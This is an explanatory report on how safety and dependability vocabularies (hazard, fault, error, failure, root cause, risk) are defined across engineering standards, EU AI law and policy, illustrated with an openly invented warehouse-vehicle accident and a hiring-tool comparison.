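# Risk, hazard, fault, failure and cause in AI: what the terms mean and why inconsistent use hampers failure analysis

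## What do hazard, fault, failure, cause and risk mean in one worked example?

Failure analysis is the study of how a technical system went wrong or could go wrong. Its vocabulary has two main origins. Safety engineers, who study how people get hurt, supplied *harm*, *hazard* and *risk*. Computer engineers, who study how machines fail to deliver what their users need, supplied *fault*, *error* and *failure*. A joint committee of two of their professional bodies began work on agreed definitions in 1980. People who build, regulate and investigate artificial intelligence (AI) use both sets of words. Many AI systems are based on machine learning, in which engineers fit a system's behaviour to examples instead of writing instructions for it, and some of the older words are awkward to apply to such systems.

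The words are easiest to learn on a single case. The following one is an invention, and so are all its figures.

A driverless vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work, and it must brake for anyone in its path. A camera films the aisle. A detector, a machine-learning model, classifies each image as containing a person or not and passes the result to the brakes. The engineers trained the detector on many thousands of pictures of people standing and walking, but very few of people crouching. A worker crouches in the aisle to read a label on a bottom shelf. The detector returns "no person", so the vehicle does not brake. It hits the worker and breaks his ankle.

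### From the hazard to the injury

A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, as defined in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, notes in its risk lexicon that hazards include products, substances and processes. In this example, the hazard is the moving vehicle near people, even when the vehicle works perfectly. A **hazardous situation** is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Here, one begins when the worker crouches in the vehicle's path.

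**Harm** is injury, damage or interference with rights that people actually suffer, in this case the broken ankle. ISO/IEC's definition covers only health, property and the environment. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), a European standard still open for comment, adds rights. Rights would matter in the warehouse if the operator kept the camera's footage and used it to time the workers' breaks.

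Describing what happens inside the machine requires the other three terms, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines in relation to *service*, meaning a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A **failure** is the event in which the service departs from correct service, here the vehicle not braking. CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which deals with record-keeping in AI systems, explicitly counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. An **error** is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, here the state "no person" while a person is there. A **fault** is the judged or supposed cause of an error, here the shortage of crouching images. In learning theory, "error" can also mean the distance between the function that training produced and the best one available, and *Machine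 Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses footnotes to mark where the word has that sense.

A **failure mode** is the form a failure takes. The vehicle in the example fails by not braking at all. Other failure modes would be braking too late or braking when nobody is in the way. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that the system signals to its users from those it does not. The failure in the example was unsignalled, because no warning light came on to give the worker a reason to move. The **failure effect** is the result of the failure mode in the larger system or in the world, here a collision. The collision is distinct from the harm, because a slow vehicle can bump into someone without hurting him.

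Whether an event is called a fault, an error or a failure depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the detector alone, its service is a correct answer about each image, so "no person" is already a failure. If the system is the whole vehicle, the same answer is an error, because it is internal and the vehicle has not yet behaved incorrectly. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of a component causes a fault in the system that contains it. A manager who treats the whole warehouse as the system could therefore record the vehicle's failure to brake as a fault. All three descriptions are correct, but people who use all three in a meeting without naming the system will make little progress. In what follows, the system is the vehicle.

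The words "judged or supposed" in the definition of a fault matter because the judgement can be hard to check when behaviour is learned. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared how often eight detectors missed people in different poses, using street images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who were seen from the side, had their legs parallel or had straight elbows. They also missed people more often when lower-body joints were hidden than when the head or upper body was. The study did not test crouching, but its results make the invented fault believable, and it names unbalanced data as one source of such differences.

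Its figures also give a reason for caution, because the detectors did worse on pedestrians with straight elbows, who made up about 75% of those in the test images, than on those with bent ones. The detectors may have been trained on a different mix of poses, but a common pose is clearly not always easy to detect. To establish that the shortage of crouching images is the fault, the warehouse engineers would have to add such images, retrain the detector and see whether the misses become rarer.

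Adding images of people in unusual poses also takes effort. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes a set of orchard images for person detection that deliberately includes people falling, lying down and standing on ladders, because people in these positions may be unable to get out of the way. The dataset's makers simulated every fall with a mannequin to keep participants safe. Even so, the unusual poses made up only about a seventeenth of the orange-grove data and a sixth of the apple data.

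"Cause" is the loosest of these terms because it can apply to every step in the sequence. A collection plan that never mentioned posture may have caused the shortage of images, which caused the error, which caused the failure. The **root cause** is the cause at which an investigation stops because the investigators expect that correcting it will prevent a recurrence. A team that stops at the shortage of images will add pictures of people crouching, but if it goes on to examine the collection plan, it may also discover that there are no pictures of people on ladders. A **contributing factor** is a condition that made the failure or the harm more likely but isn't named as the main cause, such as dim light in the aisle or a label that people have to crouch to read.

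### Calculating the risk

**Risk** is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose the vehicle meets a person 10,000 times a year. The table starts with those encounters and ends with the resulting injuries.

| Factor | Value | What remains, per year | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a person | 10,000 | 10,000 encounters | Routes that avoid aisles where people are working |
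| Share with a worker crouching in the path | 1% | 100 encounters | Labels and small goods on higher shelves |
| Share of those workers whom the detector misses | 5% | 5 failures to brake | More crouching images, or a second sensor |
| Share of misses that injure someone | 10% | 0.5 injuries | Lower speed, a soft bumper, a warning sound |

The expected number of injuries is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years on average. If the encounters are independent, the probability of at least one injury in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The probability of no injury in two years is e^(−1), or about 37%, so two years without an injury are weak evidence that the vehicle is safe.

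Risk depends on the severity of the injuries as well as the expected number, 0.5 a year. Half a crushed leg a year is a much greater risk than half a bruise a year. Where injuries vary, the calculation can count each kind separately. If one injury in ten is a crushed leg and the rest are bruises, the warehouse should expect 0.45 bruises and 0.05 crushed legs a year. A manager might accept that many bruises but shut the aisle because of the crushed legs. Severity does not have to be a number, as a note in the draft *AI Risk Management* points out, and an ordered list from bruise to death is often enough.

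The rows correspond closely to the three components into which ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm. The first two rows cover exposure to the hazard, the third covers the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the fourth covers the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Each has its own remedy, and often a different party is responsible for it. For example, the warehouse planner controls the routes, but only the supplier of the detector can retrain it.

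Halving any one of the four factors halves the result to 0.25, so the remedies can't be ranked by arithmetic alone. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A lower top speed belongs to the first group because it changes how the vehicle operates. The detector and its brake look more like a protective device, since they shield people from a hazard that remains in place. A sign asking workers not to crouch is information for users, so it comes last. If the detector is a protective device, then retraining it, the remedy that the word "fault" suggests, improves a guard, and the engineers should look at speed and routes before they rely on it.

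The 5% is less reliable than the other values. If crouching people are rare in the training images, they are probably rare in the test images too, and the shortage that produced the fault would then also make the risk hard to estimate. Suppose the engineers had 20 test pictures of crouching workers and the detector missed one. The measured miss rate is 5%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, which corresponds to roughly 0.01 to 2.5 injuries a year.

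The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold. A detector gives each answer a confidence score, and the vehicle ignores answers that score below a threshold chosen by engineers. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the detector with the fewest misses, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% of pedestrians with no threshold and 10.8% with the threshold at 0.75. The warehouse could therefore reduce misses without new images by lowering the threshold, but the vehicle would brake more often when nobody is there.

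### Where the chain breaks

The accident is a good example because it runs clearly from fault to injury, but it is slightly misleading because most of the time the chain stops before anyone is injured.

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant when it is not producing an error. In 9,900 of the 10,000 encounters nobody is crouching, so the shortage of crouching images makes no difference. The detector also finds 95 of the 100 crouching workers, so crouching alone does not activate the fault. Something else has to coincide with it, perhaps dark overalls against a dark pallet. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when its activation is not systematically reproducible. Such faults are hard to investigate, because an engineer who crouches in the same aisle the next morning to repeat the accident will most likely see the vehicle stop.

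An error can also disappear before it does any damage. The detector may miss the worker in one image and find him in the next, while there is still room to brake. Or the vehicle may carry a laser scanner that stops it for any obstacle, even if the camera misses him. The scanner is an example of protective redundancy, an extra part meant to keep an error from becoming a failure. If it caught nine out of ten errors, the expected injuries would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 a year. But that figure holds only if the scanner's success doesn't depend on the worker's posture. If its beam sweeps the aisle at waist height, it will pass over the same crouching workers whom the camera misses, and the improvement may be close to zero.

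Failures are often harmless. On average, 4.5 of the five failures to brake each year injure nobody, because the worker hears the vehicle and jumps aside or it only brushes his sleeve. A warehouse that records only injuries will have about one case to study every two years, compared with ten if it records every failure.

People find it hardest to accept that harm can occur without any failure. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, needs 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 0.6 metres before the brakes act and another metre before it stops. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead, the vehicle will hit him at about 1.5 metres per second, even if the detector finds him at once and the brakes work as designed.

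Someone may object that a vehicle that hits people cannot be delivering correct service, and Avižienis and colleagues leave room for this view. They judge failure against the system's purpose, which the written specification may describe badly, so they accept that failures can be disputable and that people sometimes recognise one only by its consequences. The vehicle did not fail if its purpose is "brake for people", but it did if its purpose is "never hit anyone". In the second case, the fault lies in the specification, which allowed 2 metres per second beside a blind corner.

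Car makers have met the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their established safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. A companion standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), covers hazards caused by a **functional insufficiency**, a limit in the specification or performance that can lead to harm even when no part is broken. ISO gives a system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly as one example, and describes such factors as particularly relevant to machine learning. Under this definition, even the missed crouching worker might be a case of functional insufficiency rather than fault.

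The rest of this report uses these meanings by default, but important sources define the terms differently. Engineering standards disagree about fault and failure, and AI laws and policy documents disagree about risk and hazard. Translation can add to the confusion. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, notes that the French word *risque* also means "hazard".

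## Why do standards disagree about faults, errors and failures?

Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which a fault causes an error and the error causes a failure. In the main international vocabulary of software engineering, however, an error can come first and show up as a fault in the program. In the vocabulary for the reliability of electrical equipment, a failure usually comes first, and the fault is the resulting condition. All of these orders appear in official or widely cited definitions, so carelessness doesn't explain the differences. A company that builds a driverless vehicle may have to work with several of these definitions at once.

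### Which word comes first

Avižienis and colleagues chose labels that follow existing engineering terms such as fault tolerance, error correction and failure rate, but they did not present these labels as the only possible ones. The important part of their scheme is the distinction between a cause, a wrong internal state and a departure from correct service. Swapping the labels would leave these concepts unchanged but confuse people used to the existing terms.

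*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adopts definitions from the 2017 edition of the software vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, so that people who assess AI share a set of terms. In that vocabulary, an error is either an erroneous state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the manifestation of an error in software. A failure is a system's loss of the ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits, and it can happen when the system encounters a fault.

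Khlaaf warned that the terms vary between standards and domains, and the definitions she chose leave readers to work out from context whether "error" means a human action or an erroneous state. If it means a human action, the sequence makes sense, because a programmer's mistake leaves a fault in the code and the fault produces a failure. But if it means an erroneous state, the definitions put that state before the fault, which reverses the order in Avižienis's scheme. The definition of a fault also mentions only software, so it is unclear whether a snapped camera cable counts as one.

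An older IEEE glossary used "error" even more broadly. The IT Law Wiki reproduces four senses from it: a difference between a computed value and the correct one, such as 30 metres; an incorrect instruction in a program; an incorrect result, such as 12 where the answer is 10; and a wrong action by a programmer or operator. Under the 2004 scheme, the incorrect instruction is a fault and the incorrect result is a failure once it reaches the user, so the glossary's "error" covers almost the whole chain.

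Part 192 of the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, which covers reliability, defines a failure in Electropedia as "loss of ability to perform as required", with a note that the failure of an item results in a fault of that item. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines the fault as the resulting inability to perform, as long as it is due to an internal state. For example, a lamp fails when it burns out, and then has a fault until somebody changes it. The lighting part of the same vocabulary, in Electropedia's *failure* (2020), also distinguishes the event from the state, but has a note that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software.

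Marvin Rausand, whose work on reliability many engineers cite, also puts the fault last. In his account, as summarised by Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, a failure may originate from an error, which is a discrepancy between an actual value and the correct one. A failed state commonly follows the failure, and the fault is the condition responsible for that state or associated with it. Rausand also allows a fault to arise without a prior failure, from a deficiency in the item, its location or its application.

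Safety standards for particular technologies add further definitions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems. The OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, reproduces the standard's definition of a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's capability to perform a required function. Under this definition, a fault precedes the loss of function, although a note acknowledges that the electrotechnical vocabulary uses "fault" for the inability to perform the function. The IEC also publishes that vocabulary, so its own definitions differ.

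*The Information Processing Factory* (Rambo, Donyanavard and colleagues, 2019) uses the definition of failure from ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, which is the termination of a system's ability to perform a function as required. Aviation has separate safety assessment guidance in ARP4761 and its European counterpart, ED-135. Delseny and colleagues, a group that included engineers from aviation, railways and car making, reported that definitions of fault and error vary with the domain and the reference. They found agreement only that both are more or less direct causes of a failure. Their white paper adopted the dependability meaning of "fault", but they allowed themselves to use "fault" and "error" interchangeably where the causal chain was not the main topic.

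### One accident in five vocabularies

The table applies five of these vocabularies to the warehouse accident, with the whole vehicle as the system. Here, a gap in what the detector learned is assumed to count as something wrong with the detector. Not every engineer would accept that, since no part is broken.

| Vocabulary | Planner ignores posture when collecting images | Detector is weak on crouching people | State "no person" while a worker is there | Vehicle does not brake | Order of the words |
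|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability, from Avižienis and colleagues | Human omission that results in a fault | Fault | Error | Failure | Fault, error, failure |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, from Khlaaf | Error | Fault | Error | Failure | Error, fault, failure |
| IEC 60050-192, from Electropedia | Human error | Fault | Error | Failure | Failure then fault for breakdowns; fault then failure for software |
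| Rausand, from Sitorus and colleagues | Source of a deficiency | Fault | Error | Failure | Error, failure, fault |
| IEC 61508, from the OPC Foundation | Design mistake | Fault | Error | Failure | Fault, then loss of function |

The three middle columns agree despite the conflicting definitions, so engineers from any of these traditions could mostly understand each other's descriptions of the accident. The traditions disagree in the first column, where software engineers call the planner's omission an error, and in the last, where the order of the terms depends on whether something broke or was wrong from the start.

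Control engineers would also disagree about the vehicle's behaviour. The IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a failure as a permanent interruption of a system's ability to perform a required function, and a malfunction as an intermittent irregularity. The vehicle brakes normally for the next worker, so a control engineer would record a malfunction rather than a failure. A manager who counts failures across several suppliers could find that one reports far fewer than the rest merely because its engineers trained in a different field.

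### Broken parts and wrong designs

Much of the disagreement arose because each profession dealt with a different kind of trouble. People who maintain hardware typically deal with items that work, break, wait for repair and work again. They call the moment when an item breaks a failure, and the period that follows a fault. They need both words because they count breakdowns and because the time spent out of service costs money. Suppose a camera runs for an average of 2,000 hours before a failure, and the fault lasts the two hours a technician needs to replace it. The camera's availability is 2,000 / (2,000 + 2), or about 99.9%.

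The history supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Avižienis and colleagues trace an ISO definition of dependability to the international organisation for telephony, at a time when telephone companies cared mainly about availability. When a relay wore out, a telephone company could do little except replace it quickly, so it makes sense that "fault" came to mean the condition a repair crew finds on arrival.

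Software does not wear out in this way. A flaw introduced by a programmer's mistake is there from the first day, but the program may run correctly for years before some input reaches it. Software engineers therefore need a word for a flaw that exists before anything has gone wrong, and they use "fault". They also need a word for the programmer's mistake, which is one meaning of "error" in software.

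Safety engineers draw the same contrast between random and systematic failures. Random hardware failures have measurable rates. A **systematic failure**, as Khlaaf reports from ISO 26262, has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the documentation or a similar factor can remove. Her example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. The failure may occur only with certain timing, so it looks random to the user, but its cause is always present in the design.

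Replacing a dead camera with another of the same model fixes the problem, but replacing the detector with an identical copy changes nothing. The same is true of backups. If two cameras are each dark 1% of the time and break independently, both are dark only 0.01% of the time. If two identical detectors receive the same images and each misses 5% of crouching workers, they miss the same workers, so the pair still misses 5%. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept identical channels as protection against physical faults, but ask for separately designed ones against design faults that recur reliably.

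Later editors have had to adapt the hardware definitions to software. Part 192 of Electropedia has a separate entry for a software fault, which it defines as a state that prevents a software item from performing as required. The fault may lie dormant until a trigger activates it. Electropedia's *software failure* (2015) defines the failure as the manifestation of such a fault, which recurs until somebody removes the fault. The same vocabulary therefore puts failure before fault for hardware such as a burnt-out lamp, but fault before failure for software. The general entry for a fault covers both orders, because it allows a fault to result from a failure or from an earlier deficiency in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance.

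The words "loss" and "termination" cause a harder problem, because they suggest that the system could once do what it now fails to do. If the detector never recognised a crouching worker in dark overalls against a dark pallet, no ability ended on the day of the accident. Saying that the vehicle had a general ability to brake for people and lost it for a few seconds strains the ordinary meaning of both words, because the vehicle would then lose and regain that ability several times a year without any change inside it.

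Some definitions avoid the problem. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, lists three from different standards and handbooks. One defines failure as an event in which a system does not perform a required function within specified limits. Another, like Khlaaf's definition, includes either termination of the ability to perform or an inability to perform within limits. These two SEBoK definitions fit the warehouse vehicle whether or not it ever had the ability. For learned systems, such wording is better than "termination" alone because nobody has to establish what the system could do before.

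### Human acts and machine states

The vocabularies agree least about the planner's omission. Part 192 distinguishes people's errors from machines' by adding the adjective "human". Electropedia's *error* (2024) is a discrepancy between an actual value or condition and the correct one, and a component's failure or the activation of a systematic fault can cause it. Its *human error* (2015) is a discrepancy between what a person did or omitted to do and what that person intended or ought to have done. The distinction is lost when people leave out the adjective. For example, the log entry "error in person detection" could mean that the detector's output was wrong or that a technician misread a value while setting it up.

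Avižienis and colleagues place human acts among the causes of faults. They distinguish unintended mistakes from deliberate but bad decisions, and accidents from incompetence. Classifying the planner's omission would therefore need more evidence than the detector can provide. He made a mistake if he never thought of posture, but a bad decision if he left it out to save money. A board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether he was incompetent, as Avižienis and colleagues note for cases that involve injury or economic loss.

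Engineers also analyse people and machines separately for an organisational reason. Sun, Gautham and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment*, excluded human error from the core of one family of safety methods because human factors specialists had traditionally dealt with it. They cited the certification of commercial aircraft, where work on human factors and work on system safety still ran mostly in parallel under separate rules. A specialist in either field can use "error" in one sense for years without meeting anyone who uses it in the other.

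This division is awkward for machine learning because people determine so much of a system's behaviour through the data they collect and label. If an annotator labels a crouching worker as a pallet, she makes an error in the software engineer's sense. The wrong label is a fault in the training data, and the detector that learns from it may later enter an erroneous state. If a report uses "error" for both the annotator's mistake and the detector's state, readers could easily think it blames the annotator for something the detector did, or the reverse.

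### How much of the conflict the recursion removes

Avižienis and colleagues define a system as a set of components, each of which is itself a system. The division stops at any component whose internal structure the analyst cannot see or does not care about. A component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, so the chain from fault to failure repeats at every level.

Suppose the cable of the vehicle's camera snaps. The camera stops delivering images, which is a failure of the camera and leaves the vehicle with a fault. The vehicle's software keeps the last result it received, "no person", which becomes an error when a worker steps into the aisle. The vehicle does not brake, which is a failure of the vehicle. The full sequence is failure, fault, error, failure. A reliability engineer who looks after cameras describes the first two steps and so puts failure before fault, while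 a dependability engineer who looks after vehicles describes the last three and puts fault first. Most of the contradiction over which word comes first arises because they are describing different parts of the same sequence.

A smaller contradiction concerns which item has the fault. In Part 192, an item's failure results in a fault of that same item, so the camera has a fault from 10:14 until 11:00. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the vehicle has the fault, and the camera has a *service outage*, a period of incorrect service. An engineer who moves the maintenance record "camera fault, 46 minutes" from one scheme to the other must change either the word or the item, or the record will look correct but refer to the wrong thing.

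The recursion also helps with human acts, though less. This scheme counts people as systems, and the chain can run through a system's creation or modification as well as its operation. The planner can therefore be treated as a system whose service is to produce a sound collection plan. His omission is a failure of that service, and it introduces a fault into the detector. An engineer can now place the omission in the chain, but the clash of labels becomes more obvious, because software engineers call the same act an error and no choice of system boundary makes the two labels agree.

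Changing the level does not settle what an error is either. The dependability scheme defines an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, while Part 192 and IEC 61508 define it as a discrepancy between two values. Suppose a range sensor reports 3.02 metres for a worker who is 3.00 metres away, and the brakes allow for a far larger difference. The reading is an error in the second sense, but arguably not in the first, because the 2 centimetres cannot affect the braking. Counting errors in the two senses will therefore give very different totals for the same sensor. The problem of "loss", which concerns what a failure is, also arises at whatever level the analyst chooses.

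The recursion explains well why standards put the terms in different orders, and it shows where human acts fit, but it does not make the definitions equivalent. A workable rule for a mixed team, which needs no new standard, is to name the item before using any of the three words, to reserve "error" for the machine and "mistake" for the person, and to say whether a record describes a moment or a period.

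### Old definitions that stay in use

Definitions of "failure mode" still differ, even though a committee has tried to settle the term. Electropedia defines it as the manner in which a failure occurs, such as a valve that "does not open". According to Sitorus and colleagues, Rausand treats it as a description of a fault. IISE's *Z94.16*, a glossary for industrial engineers, defines it as the effect by which a failure is observed, such as an open or short circuit.

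For the warehouse vehicle, "does not brake" would fit all three definitions, but they differ when applied to a jammed brake. The IEC's definition refers to the way the brake jams, Rausand's to the brake being stuck, and IISE's to what an observer notices, perhaps that the vehicle keeps rolling. The wording is similar enough that people can swap the definitions without noticing until someone asks for a count of events and receives a list of conditions.

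Electropedia's *failure modes and effects analysis* (2015) deprecates the older name "fault mode and effects analysis" because a fault is a state and cannot logically have a mode. This change came with a revision in which Part 192 replaced most of a vocabulary from 1990 after an in-depth review, according to IEC's *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary (IEV)* (2015).

Sector documents have been slower to change. Ladkin (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, observed that much of the vocabulary in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 dated from the first edition in 1997. He still considered the 2004 dependability taxonomy useful. CCAM Taxonomy's *Fault mode* (2025), from an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, defines a fault mode as one of the possible states of a faulty product and cites the older part of the IEC vocabulary.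 Ten years after the revision, a vehicle engineer who follows that glossary will be using a term that the IEC's drafters rejected as illogical.

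## What do risk and hazard mean in AI law, standards and policy?

Disputes over *fault* and *failure* are mostly about which event comes first, while disputes over *risk* are about whose losses count and whether gains count too. A company comparing two systems may therefore choose differently depending on which standard it follows. *Hazard* has at least as many meanings as *risk*, from a moving machine to a gap in a data-collection plan.

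### Four ways to define risk

The definition of risk used so far, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects*, which engineers usually call Guide 51. The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, uses the same definition in Article 3(2). The European Commission's slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) connect this definition to Guide 51 and to other EU product laws. They contrast it with a definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be a good or bad deviation from what people expected.

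That second definition is the one in ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations. In full, it defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, repeats this wording. Under this definition, a chance that sales will beat the forecast is a risk. Two AI standards from 2023 belong to the same family: ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems for organisations that develop or use AI. The Commission's slides list the definition of risk as one of the points where both standards are not aligned with the AI Act.

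The difference partly reflects two kinds of work. Khlaaf observes that people often confuse risk management, an organisation's continuous handling of all its risks, with risk assessment, which identifies and evaluates the risks of a system. A finance department managing risk has good reason to track possible gains, but for a safety engineer they are a distraction. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts object to counting gains as risk.

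The AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the American standards institute, lies between the two families. It treats risk as a measure that combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad.

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed a fourth definition in 1981. As Touzet and colleagues summarise it, risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. An analyst who uses this definition produces a list with one row per scenario instead of a single number. Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 people every year, while another has a 1% chance each year of wrongly rejecting 10,000. Both have an expected total of 100 wrongful rejections a year, but the list shows that they differ in likelihood and consequences.

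The word "combination" in Guide 51's definition allows probability and severity to be multiplied but does not require it. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on system safety, is stricter. It defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm, an idea it traces to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Its commentary acknowledges that this definition may suggest only averages matter. It therefore allows a separate value for each kind of harm, such as deaths, property damage and extinct species, without a common unit.

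### One hiring tool, two rankings

The same systems can rank in opposite orders under the first two definitions. In this invented example, a company wants to cut its hiring costs by €200,000 a year and is choosing between two tools that screen applications. Each year, 500 qualified women and 500 qualified men apply.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving before any court case | €400,000 | €150,000 |
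| Yearly chance of a discrimination case costing €1 million | 5% | Close to 0% |
| Expected yearly saving | €350,000 | €150,000 |
| Compared with the €200,000 target | €150,000 above | €50,000 below |
| Qualified women wrongly rejected | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified men wrongly rejected | 25 | 50 |

If the company's objective is the saving, tool A looks better under ISO 31000. On average, uncertainty leaves the company €150,000 above its target, although a very cautious manager might still refuse tool A because a year with a court case would cost a net €600,000. Under the AI Act's definition, tool A is clearly worse because it wrongly rejects 75 more women than men each year, while tool B treats the two groups alike.

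If the chance of a court case rises above 25%, tool A's expected saving falls below €150,000 and tool B ranks higher under both definitions. If the bias is so well hidden that the chance falls to 1%, tool A's expected saving rises to €390,000 and the company's risk falls, even though the tool still rejects the same 100 qualified women.

Under ISO 31000, the company could make fair treatment one of its objectives, and it might well then choose tool B. But the company would decide whether to include fairness and how much weight to give it against money. Under the AI Act it has no such choice, because harm to applicants counts whatever the company's objectives are.

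Even under the AI Act's definition, someone has to judge how severe a wrongful rejection is. In one example, Khlaaf rates the risk from a language model whose biased output disproportionately harms some groups as critical, on a scale that refers to physical or mental injuries to several people. A woman who loses a job offer may suffer no injury of that kind, so someone using a scale built around injuries could rate tool A too low.

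### "High risk" and "presenting a risk"

EU law also uses "risk" in ways that do not involve calculating probability and severity for a particular system. The Commission's slides sort AI systems into prohibited practices with "unacceptable risk", such as social scoring; high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment; systems that must meet transparency rules, such as chatbots; and systems with minimal or no risk. Both hiring tools would normally count as high-risk because of their purpose, even though tool B shows no gap between women and men.

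There are exceptions, for example for systems that only perform a narrow procedural task. But a compliance specialist explained in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* that these exceptions do not apply to a listed system that profiles people. A tool that scores individual applicants would probably profile them. The rules for employment systems apply from 2 December 2027.

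A third use appears in CEN's draft on record-keeping, which borrows a definition from EU product law. Under that definition, a product "presenting a risk" could harm health, safety or other public interests to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. A system with a small, acceptable risk therefore has a risk under Article 3(2) but does not "present a risk". An engineer who knew only the Article 3(2) definition might log almost every system as presenting a risk.

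### The European draft standard

The AI Act does not define harm or hazard, as the Commission's slides point out. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) should define both. CEN's draft on record-keeping, prEN 18229-1, reproduces the main definitions from prEN 18228. *Hazard* and *hazardous situation* have the same meanings there as in the warehouse example, and *harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights.

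A note adds that interference with a right counts as harm whether or not the person is aware of it. The women who never learn why tool A rejected them have therefore been harmed, though they might not have been under Guide 51, which leaves out rights.

The draft is also narrower than Guide 51 because it counts damage to property or the environment as harm only when the damage can injure people or interfere with their rights. If the warehouse vehicle crushes a pallet of glasses in an empty aisle, the damage is harm under Guide 51 but probably not under the draft. The draft's definition of a hazardous situation still mentions property, so the pallet seems to be in a hazardous situation from which no harm can follow. The drafters could remove this inconsistency before the standard is final.

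*AI Risk Management* covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes the management of risks faced by organisations. It therefore covers the risk to the rejected women in the hiring example, but not the possible €1 million court case. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the reason for this focus is that the Act aims to protect individuals, whereas existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The JRC considers these two tasks fundamentally different, and the hiring example suggests they are.

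The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The supplier of tool B would therefore have to justify its own limit on wrongful rejections.

Companies cannot yet rely on the draft to show that they comply with the law. Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and the German public enquiry on *AI Risk Management* runs from 11 September to 11 November 2026, so the wording may still change. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference for EN 18286, a related standard on quality management.

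### Is a hazard a thing, a state, an event or a cause?

Guide 51's definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm" is so broad that others have narrowed it, in different ways. ISO 26262 counts only harm from malfunctioning behaviour, so the warehouse vehicle would not be a hazard under its definition while it works as designed, even if it is moving among people.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to analysing AI systems with her method, gives this definition. For the warehouse, the state could be that the vehicle is moving too fast to stop within the distance it can see, and the worst case is that a worker steps out from behind a shelf. The definition is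 useful to designers because they can limit the vehicle's speed but cannot control when a worker steps out. It also covers accidents in which every part works correctly.

Definitions of this type can make almost any state a hazard, because almost any state leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. *Definitions and Terminology* objects that a similar definition would make an airliner's routine flight a hazard, because the aircraft might fly into a storm. The chapter instead defines a hazard as a phenomenon that substantially raises risk without making an accident certain. Under this definition, dim light in the aisle could be a hazard, but ordinary driving could not. This avoids the airliner problem, but analysts must agree on what normal risk is and how large a rise is substantial.

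The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "hazard" to mean a kind of event. It proposed its definitions after more than 18 months of deliberation, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on its AI policy site. An **AI incident** is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, property, communities, the environment or the running of critical infrastructure. Violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights also count. An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not caused harm.

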